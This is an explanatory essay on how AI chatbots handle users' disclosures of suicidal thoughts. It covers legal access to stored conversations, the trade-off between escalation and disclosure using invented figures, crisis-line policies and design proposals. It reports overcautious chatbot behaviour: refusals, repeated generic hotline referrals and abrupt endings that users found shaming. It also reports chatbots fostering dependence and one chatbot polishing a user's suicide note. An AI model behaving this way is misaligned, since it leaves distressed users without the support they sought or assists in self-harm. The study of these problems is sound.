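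In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect documents that a criminal defendant had created with Claude, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. The case didn't involve mental health, and other courts don't have to follow it, but the same argument would work at least as well against someone who claimed that a chatbot was their therapist.

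Deleting a conversation may not help either. In May 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Users who deleted conversations during those months had less control over them than they probably thought, because of a lawsuit they weren't part of.

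Governments also ask for data. OpenAI reported figures on these requests for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* gives those for the first half of 2026.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, not conversations | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The number of requests for content then nearly doubled. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and nothing suggests that many of the requests involved suicidal thoughts. User data now seems to reach the police more often through OpenAI's own referrals than through requests, since the company made more referrals in three months of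 2026 than it received requests for content in the previous six months.

Anthropic also requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, before it gives a government information about a user, except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. It normally tells users when a government requests their information. Anthropic explains in a report on such requests that a search warrant can cover both the user's messages and Claude's replies.

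The chatbots that promised confidentiality to people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues couldn't guarantee it, because a chatbot doesn't control the records of the company that runs it, and that company can't refuse every court order.

### What each measure takes away

The table below shows how far each measure removes the things that can make a machine easier to talk to. "Anonymity" here means that in practice nobody connects the words with the person, since a company can usually trace a named account. The entries are inferred from how the measures work, not from experiments. For judgement, "partly" usually means that someone finds out, but that person is a stranger or learns only the topic.

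| Measure | Removes anonymity? | Adds an onlooker? | Exposes the user to judgement? | Removes control over consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply from the chatbot | No | No | No | No |
| Automatic scanning | No | No person | No | Partly, since it can trigger other steps |
| Helpline number or banner | No | No, unless the user calls | No, unless the user calls | No |
| Ending the conversation | No | No | Possibly, if it feels like rejection | Partly, since the user loses the listener |
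| Human review | Partly | Yes, a stranger | Partly | Partly |
| Trusted Contact alert | Yes | Yes, but only to the subject | Partly | Partly, since the user chooses the person but not the moment |
| Alert to a parent | Yes | Yes, but only to the subject | Partly | Mostly |
| Referral to police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court access to stored conversations | Yes | Yes, perhaps years later | Yes | Yes |

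## Do safety measures make people say less, and when is that worth it?

Safety measures probably make some people say less to chatbots, but nobody seems to have measured how much. No published field trial appears to compare what users disclose before and after a chatbot becomes able to alert someone. OpenAI could make that comparison for its Trusted Contact feature but doesn't seem to have published one. The closest experiments tested chatbots that remember their users or bring in a professional, and found small effects or none.

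Even if escalation silences people, it may still be worth using if it helps enough of those who go on talking.

### Chatbots that remember or bring in a professional

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, gave 127 Americans two short conversations with a chatbot, about a day apart. Half met a "friendly stranger" that promised to forget everything. The others met a "friendly companion" that promised to remember, and could see their first conversation during the second. One conversation was about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other about harmless subjects such as music and cooking.

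| Conversation about loneliness | Chatbot that would forget | Chatbot that would remember |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with disclosing (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 5.54 |
| Honesty, by the person's own rating (1 to 7) | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Words written | 86 | 73 |

Only the difference in comfort was statistically significant. It was larger when loneliness came up in the first conversation. When people had already chatted about their hobbies, it could be due to chance. People wrote 15% less to the chatbot that would remember, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect that small.

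The two chatbots also differed in more than memory, since one called itself a stranger and the other a companion. And neither group expected a person to act on what they said. (The researchers stored everyone's messages, including those the chatbot had promised to forget, but didn't read them. A real support service couldn't honestly make that promise.)

*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) came closer to a before-and-after test. In a four-week study, people wrote about sensitive and ordinary topics with a chatbot, which later introduced a mental health professional and shared what they said with that person. They kept telling the chatbot equally personal things afterward, so bringing in a human doesn't always make people more guarded. But the professional was there to offer support, and people who fear a hospital stay or a visit from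 the police might react very differently.

The evidence on privacy notices is self-reported. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said a privacy panel had made them think more about what they tell chatbots. One had started removing or faking private details. A suicidal person who did this could still describe their thoughts openly, but the chatbot's company would find it harder to send help.

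Telling users about human review can discourage some of them from sharing private information. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) mentions a user who advised others not to enter anything private into Google's Bard (now Gemini) because a notice said that human reviewers processed conversations. Other users pointed out that ChatGPT gave no similar warning. Some people may therefore be open with a chatbot only because they don't know who can read the conversation.

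Monitoring had a similar effect on social media users. *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that some participants posted less and expressed fewer emotions once they knew they were being monitored. But in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, people with depression in Hong Kong spoke well of how a new chatbot balanced privacy with safety monitoring. They had helped design the chatbot, so they knew what the monitoring was for and may have judged it more favorably than other patients would.

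Clinical trials haven't shown whether safety measures make people say less. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that only a few of the chatbots studied had ongoing human oversight. Comparing those with the rest would show little, because they also differ in purpose, users and quality of replies. A useful trial would randomly assign people to the same chatbot with or without alerts, and tell them which version they had.

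### How people react to refusals and referrals

There is more evidence on how people feel when a chatbot declines to talk or sends them elsewhere. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They counted a reply as a refusal if it didn't engage with the request as the user expected, even if it only changed the subject.

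Users rated refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, both close to neutral on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. But only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal, and the examples that participants rated came mostly from news reports and Reddit posts, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones.

A referral can apparently make people feel watched even when it leaves their privacy intact. In the interviews, one man described telling a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it told him to see a doctor. Nobody else had learned what he said, but he felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to his information, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side.

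Other users reacted differently. One was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. Another switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss a subject. After a refusal, users like this one may only take their disclosures to another chatbot, whose safeguards could be better or worse.

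A professional in the study said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, some clients get upset and think, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." A therapist who sees the client every week has a chance to repair the relationship, but the professional doubted that an AI could. This is one clinician's impression, and nobody has measured the effect in chatbots.

Repetition may also matter. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 81% of the people they surveyed had received generic or repetitive replies from a chatbot, and 64% of those said a chatbot should not respond that way. People who got more of these replies also reported worse outcomes after their conversations. But the replies may not have caused the worse outcomes, since people in a worse state may trigger more standard safety messages.

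The effect of referrals would now be hard to study by comparing existing chatbots, because nearly all of them refer users immediately. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a statement about suicide, and 99.7% of the first replies recommended outside help. The simulated user then kept refusing until the chatbot stopped recommending it or the user had refused ten times.

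After the first refusal, the chatbots behaved very differently. Four of them show the range.

| Replies after a refusal | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Someone using Gemini 3.7 Flash would have received the same advice repeatedly, with hardly any questions about their safety. Claude Opus 5.5 would have listened willingly and nearly always stopped recommending other help after the first refusal, but in 76% of its conversations it recommended help again after the user had changed the subject. The chatbots that accepted refusals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could keep people talking but leave them more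 dependent on the chatbot. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the person from seeking it.

Nepal and colleagues used a scripted user that gave the same answers whatever the chatbot did, so we can't tell from their study which approach makes people say more. They also tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps.

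*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, was less likely to invite further conversation when users showed more signs of suicide risk. Users who noticed this could learn to hide those signs.

### How much more must escalation help?

Even without a measured effect, we can work out how large a loss of disclosure would be acceptable. The numbers in this example are invented.

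Suppose 600 people at risk of suicide confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody else will find out, and 10% of them, or 60 people, get help they wouldn't otherwise have had. If the chatbot starts alerting others and only 300 people still confide in it, it must help more than 20% of them to help more people than before.

In general, escalation does better only if:

share helped with escalation ÷ share helped in private > disclosures in private ÷ disclosures with escalation

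Here the right-hand side is 600 ÷ 300 = 2, so escalation has to be more than twice as helpful per disclosure.

| People who still disclose, out of 600 | Share that escalation must help to break even |
|---|---|
| 540 | 11% |
| 450 | 13% |
| 300 | 20% |
| 150 | 40% |
| 60 | 100% |

Suppose support without escalation would help 60 people. If escalation makes only a few people stop disclosing, it needs to be only slightly more helpful to the rest to make up for the loss. If fewer than 60 people still disclose, escalation does worse even if it helps all of them.

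Earlier research on human listeners gives a rough idea of how much safety measures might reduce disclosure. In the National Guard study, reports of suicidal thoughts were about 1.6 times as common when no referral could follow. Among soldiers leaving Iraq, they were almost four times as common, though the form that could lead to a referral also carried the soldiers' names. In Maryland, disclosures of child abuse by patients in treatment fell to zero, so offering more help per disclosure could not make up for the loss.

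The share of people helped in private is just as uncertain. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. That figure relies on users' own judgement and doesn't show how many of the others were ever at risk.

The example also assumes that people who stop telling the chatbot get no help at all. Some might tell a friend instead, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes her daughter would have done, and escalation would then leave fewer people without help than the example suggests. Escalation can also do harm, for example when an alert reaches a violent parent, and any harm should be weighed against the help it gives.

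A trial lasting a few weeks could also make escalation look better than it is. An alert can help someone on the day the feature launches, but people may not stop confiding until they hear about the alerts, perhaps through a news story about an arrest.

### If those in most danger fall silent first

Whether a safety measure is worth the lost disclosure also depends on who stops talking. Speaking of Suicide quotes an old description of a patient who stops mentioning suicidal thoughts because she has noticed that people watch her more closely after she mentions them. People in the greatest danger may have the most reason to do the same. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with more signs of risk were also less keen on resources and handoffs.

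Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 600 people who disclose in private are in immediate danger. Without escalation, 10% of these 100 and 10% of the other 500 get help. Escalation raises this to 80% for those in immediate danger and doesn't change it for the others. In both versions below, 300 people still disclose.

| People who disclose (people helped) | In private | Escalation deters everyone equally | Escalation deters those in most danger more |
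|---|---|---|---|
| In immediate danger | 100 (10) | 50 (40) | 20 (16) |
| At lower risk | 500 (50) | 250 (25) | 280 (28) |
| Total | 600 (60) | 300 (65) | 300 (44) |

If escalation deters everyone equally, it helps slightly more people than privacy does. If it mostly deters those in immediate danger, it helps 16 fewer, even though the same number disclose. Counting disclosures before and after a new safety measure would not reveal this difference.

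But even in the last column, escalation helps more of the people in immediate danger than privacy does (16 compared with 10). It does worse overall because 220 people at lower risk no longer talk to the chatbot. Anyone who thinks saving a life counts for far more than easing distress could reasonably still prefer escalation. For those in immediate danger, escalation is eight times as helpful per disclosure, so it does worse for them only if more than seven in eight stop disclosing.

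This favours escalating only the most serious cases, provided users know about the limit and believe it. If users think any mention of suicide will bring the police, those with passing thoughts of it have the same reason to stay silent as those with a plan.

### What false alarms add

So far, the example assumes that the system knows who is in danger. Suppose instead that it scans the conversations of a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. The error rates are again invented. As in the earlier example about counting these users, the system detects 90% of them, but it now wrongly flags 1% of everyone else instead of 0.1%:

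correct alerts = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

false alarms = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

share of alerts that are correct = 1,350 ÷ 11,335 ≈ 12%

A system that correctly identifies 99% of the people who aren't at risk still produces more than seven false alarms for every correct alert, because so few users are at risk.

Human review would help. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismissed 10% of the correct alerts, about 55% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the reviewers would miss another 135 people in danger, and strangers would have read the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who weren't at risk.

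Deterrence also makes the alerts less accurate. If half of the people at risk stopped mentioning it, correct alerts would fall to 675 while false alarms stayed at about 10,000, so only 6% of alerts would be right. The company might respond by making the system more sensitive, which would flag more people by mistake and give them a reason to be careful about what they say too.

In the small pilot reported in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found none serious enough to justify a phone call. The researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts and deliberately made the software sensitive, so the result doesn't show how often alerts would be wrong in a crisis service. But if every alert had gone to a relative, 8% of participants would have had to explain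 an alert that didn't justify a phone call.

### The case for acting anyway

A doctor who believes a patient is about to die acts without first estimating how many future patients might keep quiet as a result. Mehrotra, a doctor quoted by The Standard, said doctors have a responsibility to intervene when someone seems at high risk of suicide, even if that means temporarily restricting the person's freedom, and that society has decided this is acceptable. Mehrotra complained that chatbots mostly leave the person to deal with the problem by telling them to call a hotline.

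The break-even rule is incomplete because it treats a person who has just described a plan to die the same as a person who might stay silent next year. Many people think we owe more to the person we know about, especially when the danger is clear and the effect on others is a guess. A company that knew about a plan and did nothing would also find it hard to tell the person's family that it was protecting other users' trust.

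The danger is often much less clear to a chatbot company than to a doctor, though. One professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that clinicians ask whether someone has a suicide plan, intends to carry it out and has the means, and become more concerned with each yes. Another tells all her patients at the start that she may have to act if she thinks they will kill themselves, whereas many chatbot users have never heard of the alerts.

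Safety measures also silence some people, though nobody can identify them. If a chatbot's alerts save one user but lead two others to die without telling anyone, only the first will appear in the company's records. So the case for acting on a disclosure is strongest when the danger is immediate, a skilled person has checked it and the user knew in advance what might happen. It is much weaker for an automatic alert about an ambiguous message.

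### Does liability lead to blunt replies?

Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student, argue that the risk of lawsuits leads companies to make chatbots worse at helping people in distress. If a company can be held responsible for any conversation that someone later links to a suicide, its safest course is to have the chatbot push a crisis line at the first mention of distress or end the conversation. They say this can deepen shame and stop people from disclosing more. They suggest that lawmakers consider giving chatbot companies protection similar to Section 230, the American law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post.

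A family can sue over a conversation that took place, but hardly anyone can sue because a person was too afraid to start one. A company that worries only about lawsuits will therefore give too little weight to the risk that people will stay silent.

Current chatbots only partly fit the argument. Every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, as one would expect if companies wanted to protect themselves. But most of them then offered to keep talking. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one was quicker to stop recommending help. One would expect the opposite if fear of lawsuits were the main influence. The apps may be more cautious than the models behind them, and companies may also be responding to users who complained about repeated hotline messages.

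A broad liability shield could also protect a company whose chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, and it would remove one of the few ways for families to find out what happened. Miers and Yeh expect companies to invest more in safety once they face less legal risk, but they could just as easily invest less. A narrower law might protect a company that decides in good faith not to report a suicidal user, but leave it liable for replies that encourage suicide.

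## How can AI support respond to danger without deterring disclosure?

A chatbot will probably deter fewer people from disclosing if it seldom involves anyone else, explains beforehand when it would, and keeps listening the rest of the time. Some crisis lines already work roughly like this. There is some evidence for most parts of this design, but much of it comes from interviews and surveys, and in a randomised trial, one sensible idea did not change what people did.

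### Say early who might find out

People can only weigh the risk of telling someone if they know who else may hear about it. Before a conversation gets personal, a support chatbot should explain in a few plain sentences how long the company keeps messages, whether staff can read them and what would make it contact somebody.

CALM, a British suicide prevention charity for adults, does something similar. Its *Helpline confidentiality policy* lists the cases in which staff will act without consent. One is when a caller is carrying out a suicide plan and has already given the details emergency services would need. Others include terrorism, court orders and specific threats against another person. People who start a webchat automatically receive a link to the policy. CALM also tells them that it can't see their IP address, which could help locate them, so it can't send help unless they agree.

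In interviews by Tang and colleagues, users and mental health professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people came to depend on them. One professional suggested something like a medicine label, including signs that the tool may have started to do harm. But these are opinions about a hypothetical notice, and many people don't read actual notices.

Explaining the limits of confidentiality may also deter some disclosures, as the consent-form warning did with adolescents. Californian students, however, seemed to prefer a conditional promise of confidentiality to none. A vague warning is probably worse than an exact one, because a person with passing thoughts of suicide can't tell whether the vague one applies to them. Researchers could test this by comparing vague and exact wordings of the same rule.

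### When people are wrong about their privacy

Some people speak freely only because they don't know who could be listening. Mad in America, an outlet critical of the US national crisis line, 988, describes a woman who called the line because she wanted to talk anonymously. She didn't know that staff could ask emergency services to trace a call. Participants in the experiment by Cox and colleagues were also mistaken if they believed the chatbot's promise to forget what they said.

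There is a serious argument for leaving such beliefs uncorrected. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his plan to die only because he thinks nobody could read it, and the conversation persuades him to see a doctor. Correcting his mistake might have led to his death. The break-even rule for escalation would favour not correcting him, since it is based only on how many people get help.

But he is the one who is harmed if the belief turns out to be false. The conversation could come up in a custody case, and he never agreed to take that risk. One news story about an arrest could also end the belief for thousands of people at once, and they might then distrust services that really are confidential. A company that wants people to feel safe should keep less data, so that more of what they believe is true. If it can't, it should say so honestly and accept losing some disclosures.

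Promising secrecy that doesn't exist is worse than saying nothing, and it may also encourage dependence. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots promised confidentiality more often also relied on AI more (a correlation of 0.28), though this doesn't show that the promises caused the reliance.

In an emergency, such as a suicide attempt in progress, the chatbot should tell the person that it is about to alert somebody. It can do this in one sentence, without a privacy notice.

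### Keep talking after giving the number

Someone who has just mentioned suicide for the first time will probably notice whether the listener keeps talking with them. A chatbot can acknowledge what they said, give a crisis number and then continue the conversation.

One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues felt shame the first time a chatbot declined to discuss a subject. Another became angry and sad, and felt he was losing a friend. A professional they interviewed thought that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals can cause psychological harm, which may in turn raise the risk of physical harm. That is plausible, but the argument is based on users' descriptions, not measured harm. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal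 warns that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy and doesn't stop anyone from wanting to die.

The wording of a refusal seems to matter too. One user preferred it when the companion app Replika apologised that it was still learning to talk about a topic, because this didn't suggest she had done something wrong. She also preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones, because the gentle ones came in the chatbot's usual friendly voice and she couldn't tell when it was following a safety rule. A chatbot could avoid both problems by saying that it is following a safety rule and that the user hasn't broken any rule.

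A chatbot that stays in the conversation may become a substitute for other help. In one test by Nepal and colleagues, a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and turned down the crisis lines that Claude Opus 5 suggested. Claude accepted this and told the user that it was "not going anywhere". It still checked whether the user was safe, but it stopped mentioning other help. The reply sounds kind, but no company can guarantee that a chatbot will always be available.

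Nepal and colleagues compare this with suicide prevention training for laypeople. One such programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, teaches them to raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage the person to accept support and connect the person with someone who can provide it. Trainees are not meant to become the main source of support. None of the 17 chatbots combined repeated recommendations to seek help with attention to safety, admission of its limits and questions about obstacles. Nepal and colleagues think dropping the subject of help after one refusal is hard to justify, but the most persistent chatbot merely repeated itself. A better approach may be to accept the refusal, keep talking and return to the subject later from a different angle. They say nobody has yet tested which kind of continued conversation best helps people seek care.

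### Act without consent only in narrow, published cases

People who aren't in immediate danger have less reason to hide suicidal thoughts if they know that mentioning them won't bring the police. The response therefore has to depend on how urgent the danger is, and users have to know when it would involve the police.

Clinicians ask questions to judge how serious the danger is. One clinician interviewed by Tang and colleagues asks patients to rate their intent from one (no intention to act) to five (in the middle of an attempt). Each step up may call for a stronger response. Current chatbots adjust their responses to intent in some ways. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, when the simulated user expressed an intention to act instead of a passive wish to be dead, chatbots kept recommending help through only 1.26 more refusals on average. But they had about ten times the odds of recommending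 it again after the user changed the subject.

Crisis lines have more experience of deciding when to act. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation and to assess the safety of anyone who says yes. If the danger is imminent, they must first try to agree on a plan with the person, using the least invasive option that will keep them safe. They may send emergency services without consent only if the person still can't or won't take steps to stay safe, or if an attempt has begun. A supervisor must be available at all hours and reviews every case in which a counsellor asked for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) adds that staff should record how they tried to get the person to cooperate.

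Other lines draw the line elsewhere.

| Crisis line | When it acts without the person's consent |
|---|---|
| 988 (United States) | As a last resort, when danger is imminent or an attempt has begun |
| CALM, by phone (UK) | When someone is carrying out a suicide plan and has already given the details needed, or when self-harm has become life-threatening |
| CALM, by webchat (UK) | It can't send help without consent, because it can't locate the person |
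| Samaritans NYC (New York) | Never, and it doesn't use caller ID or trace calls |

Samaritans NYC presents its rule as respect for callers' autonomy. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) goes further and calls for an end to all interventions without consent.

988 Lifeline (2024) defends keeping the option of forced intervention. It argues that people who call a suicide prevention service are usually still unsure whether they want to die, that extreme distress can stop them seeing alternatives, and that psychosis or drugs may impair their judgement further. It also admits that forced intervention can cause trauma and shame, leave people with hospital bills, expose them to police violence and deter them from seeking help again.

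The US crisis line 988 rarely sends emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) covers nearly two million calls to centres in the 988 network between late 2019 and 2023. Emergency services went out after 2.0% of these calls. Staff recorded 16,402 of the dispatches as involuntary, or about one call in 120. Yet in a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that 988 would send the police if they used it, and 40% worried about being forced to go to hospital.

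Most of these people overestimate the risk, and publishing the figures might reassure them. But the fear is realistic for callers judged to be at imminent risk, because emergency services were sent without consent in 24.8% of those cases. The chance of a dispatch may also depend on which centre answers. Among four centres in 2007, the share of calls leading to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of that range, but a person deciding whether to ring can't know whether they will reach a centre with a high or low dispatch rate.

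Counsellors can also do too little. Researchers who listened in on American crisis calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Emergency services went out in six cases, the caller changed their mind in eight, and the counsellor did nothing to start a rescue in ten. Those findings led to the network's first rules on imminent risk. A rule that reserves action for the most serious cases is therefore safe only if someone reliably acts in those cases.

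A similar rule for a chatbot company might allow an alert without consent only when a trained person has read the conversation and believes an attempt has begun or is about to. The company could publish the rule, the number of alerts and how many were mistaken. It could also offer a conversation with a counsellor before considering calling anyone else. Freedenthal would like AI companies to employ mental health professionals who can take over when a user intends to act soon. None of these figures provide the comparisons that would settle the argument, which are whether people tell Samaritans NYC more than they tell 988 and whether more of its callers die.

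### Let people plan while they are calm

Clinicians already use safety planning to help patients decide in advance what to do in a crisis. Together they write down the warning signs, things the patient can do alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, and professionals or crisis lines to contact. They also agree on how to make the patient's surroundings safer. In a crisis, the patient works through the list, moving to the next step if one doesn't help.

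A safety plan is best made early, because suicidal people often can't think broadly when they most need to. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, compares the state to tunnel vision. Ajmani and colleagues count safety planning among the brief methods with evidence behind them, and 988 centres must have a tool for it. The plan can also be kept on a phone. *MYPLAN* (Andreasson, Krogh and colleagues, 2017) sets out a randomised trial of an app for managing suicidal crises.

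The plan could also cover alerts. OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets users choose who receives an alert, and a chatbot could let them choose the wording too. A woman might want her sister to read "I'm having a bad night, please ring me and don't call the police". She might also name people the chatbot should never contact, such as a violent former husband. If she knew exactly what her sister would see, she might be less afraid to tell the chatbot how she feels.

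A patient controls her own safety plan, but a company decides when to send an alert. The user may then object to an alert she agreed to months earlier. One answer is to let her cancel any alert unless the case meets the published emergency rule. The chatbot should also check from time to time whether she still wants the same contact, since they may have fallen out. Some users have nobody to name and would need the option of a counsellor. The main open question is whether people who write their own alert are more willing to name a contact, and whether they stay open afterwards.

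### Ask what makes it hard to tell someone

A person who refuses to call a helpline usually has a reason, and the right reply depends on the reason. Someone who thinks their problem isn't serious enough needs different information from someone who is afraid of being found out.

The best test of this idea had a disappointing result. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, worked with the Dutch national helpline, whose website has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of those who take it have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The researchers recruited 1,222 people with severe thoughts who were not already likely to call, and asked them all what was holding them back. Half then received a general message encouraging them to get in touch. The other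 half received a message about their particular obstacle, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

| Among the 772 people who finished | General message | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Used the link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Said their problems weren't serious enough | 23.3% | 31.2% |
| Were scared that people would find out | 10.9% | 11.1% |

The tailored message didn't get more people to use the link. People who read it rated their likelihood of contacting the helpline later 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale, but the researchers couldn't check whether they did because the helpline is anonymous. Another 450 people closed the page before the end.

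Both groups in the trial answered the question about obstacles, so the trial doesn't show that asking is useless. About a third of each group then used the link, far more than the usual share who visit the contact page. The comparison is loose, because these people had volunteered for a study that ended with a choice between a helpline button and an exit button. The tailored message was also a fixed text. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tool that follows if-then rules. A current chatbot could ask a follow-up question and respond to the answer.

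For example, another crisis number would not have helped the survey participant who feared leaving a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care. A chatbot that asked about the obstacle could have helped this person think about who might care for the husband for a few days, and explained that many kinds of help don't involve going into hospital.

The chatbot could then help the user contact someone. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that it help the user pick someone they consider safe, draft a short request, ask whether that person is free, or practise saying the difficult part. In their survey, suggestions to contact a friend or relative were associated with more contact than were suggestions to see a professional. Ajmani and colleagues argue that turning to a chatbot in a crisis is already a way of seeking help, so a good response should leave the user more prepared to take a useful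 next step and less likely to take a dangerous one.

Helping people write messages can also be risky. Sophie Rottenberg asked ChatGPT to improve her suicide note so it would hurt her family less, and her mother noticed that the note didn't sound like her. A chatbot should help with a message that asks someone for a reply, but refuse to edit a farewell. It also has no way to confirm that a relationship is safe, so it shouldn't press a reluctant user to contact a parent or partner, or promise that the person will be kind.

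### Keep less of what people say

A company can limit which conversations it is able to hand over by deleting messages after a short time, or by having the user's own phone run the software that looks for signs of danger. The phone could then show a crisis number, or ask the user's permission to contact someone, without telling the company anything.

On-device detection offers little privacy by itself if the chatbot runs on the company's computers, because the messages go there anyway. To protect privacy, the chatbot would also have to run on the phone, or the company would have to delete the messages soon after replying. A court can order a company to keep data it had planned to delete, as one did with OpenAI, so a company that promises deletion would have to mention that exception to be honest.

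People seem to care whether a chatbot keeps their messages. In a study by Cox and colleagues, people were somewhat more comfortable with a chatbot that promised to forget what they said than with one that promised to remember it. One person who used the second chatbot avoided giving names or other identifying details. The researchers stored the messages either way, so the difference came from what the chatbots said about themselves. People can't see whether a company deletes their messages, so deleting them quickly may protect people without making them more open, unless someone explains the policy and they believe it.

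Keeping less user data has drawbacks. A service can't send an ambulance to an unconscious user it can't locate. A company that deletes conversations can't study the ones that went wrong, and grieving families may never learn what a chatbot said. Users can also be hurt when a chatbot doesn't retain what they said. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues felt worse when this happened with ChatGPT. A reasonable compromise is to let the user keep a short summary that includes the safety plan. The user could read, correct and delete this summary, and the company would discard the rest.

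### Use a therapist's skills without claiming to be one

Audio-CASI's advantage over animated interviewers suggests that a face or a human character could bring back the feeling of being judged. A character can also make people depend on the chatbot. Of the 15 kinds of chatbot behaviour that Varadarajan and colleagues asked about, acting like a human therapist correlated most strongly with relying on AI (0.33). It also correlated with using AI in place of human support (0.30).

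People may not need a chatbot to play a therapist. Only 34% of participants wanted one to behave like a therapist, but at least 70% of those at risk approved of specific things therapists do, such as acknowledging feelings, checking beliefs against reality and suggesting human support. Helping people organise their thoughts looked especially useful. Among the 98 people who answered a question about suicidal or self-harm urges, this behaviour had the strongest link with having delayed acting on those urges (a correlation of 0.39). These correlations don't show cause. For example, people may ask a chatbot to play a therapist because they already depend on it.

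Whiteside thinks chatbots should keep reminding suicidal users that they are talking to a machine. If a user tries to create a character like Harry, the therapist Sophie Rottenberg confided in, Whiteside would have the chatbot decline the role and help the user work out whom to talk to. The reminder might make disclosure easier, since people in the experiment with Ellie were less afraid of being judged when they believed they were talking to a computer. But if a chatbot repeats the same reminder in every reply, it will soon sound like the generic messages users dislike.

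Familiarity can sometimes help. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, people who had chatted about hobbies the day before enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the "friendly companion" than with the "friendly stranger" (5.70 vs. 4.77 out of 7). A chatbot can remember what matters to someone and respond warmly without having a face or a human name, or claiming to be qualified.

### Children and teenagers

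Parents have a claim to know when their child is in danger that they wouldn't have if the child were an adult. They are responsible for the child's care and can often do things the child can't, such as arranging treatment or making the home safer. A 13-year-old may also be less able than an adult to judge the risks of secrecy.

Services that normally promise confidentiality make an exception when they learn that a child is at risk. Samaritans' *privacy statement* says that the British and Irish helpline can't guarantee confidentiality in such cases and may have to share information with the police, emergency services or child protection services.

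The most common reason teenagers gave for hiding things from therapists was that their parents might find out, so an automatic alert for any mention of suicide could stop many of them from disclosing suicidal thoughts. A better rule would base alerts on urgency, as it does for adults, but with a lower threshold. A parent has a strong claim to know about a suicide plan, but a much weaker claim to know about every dark thought a 17-year-old has typed.

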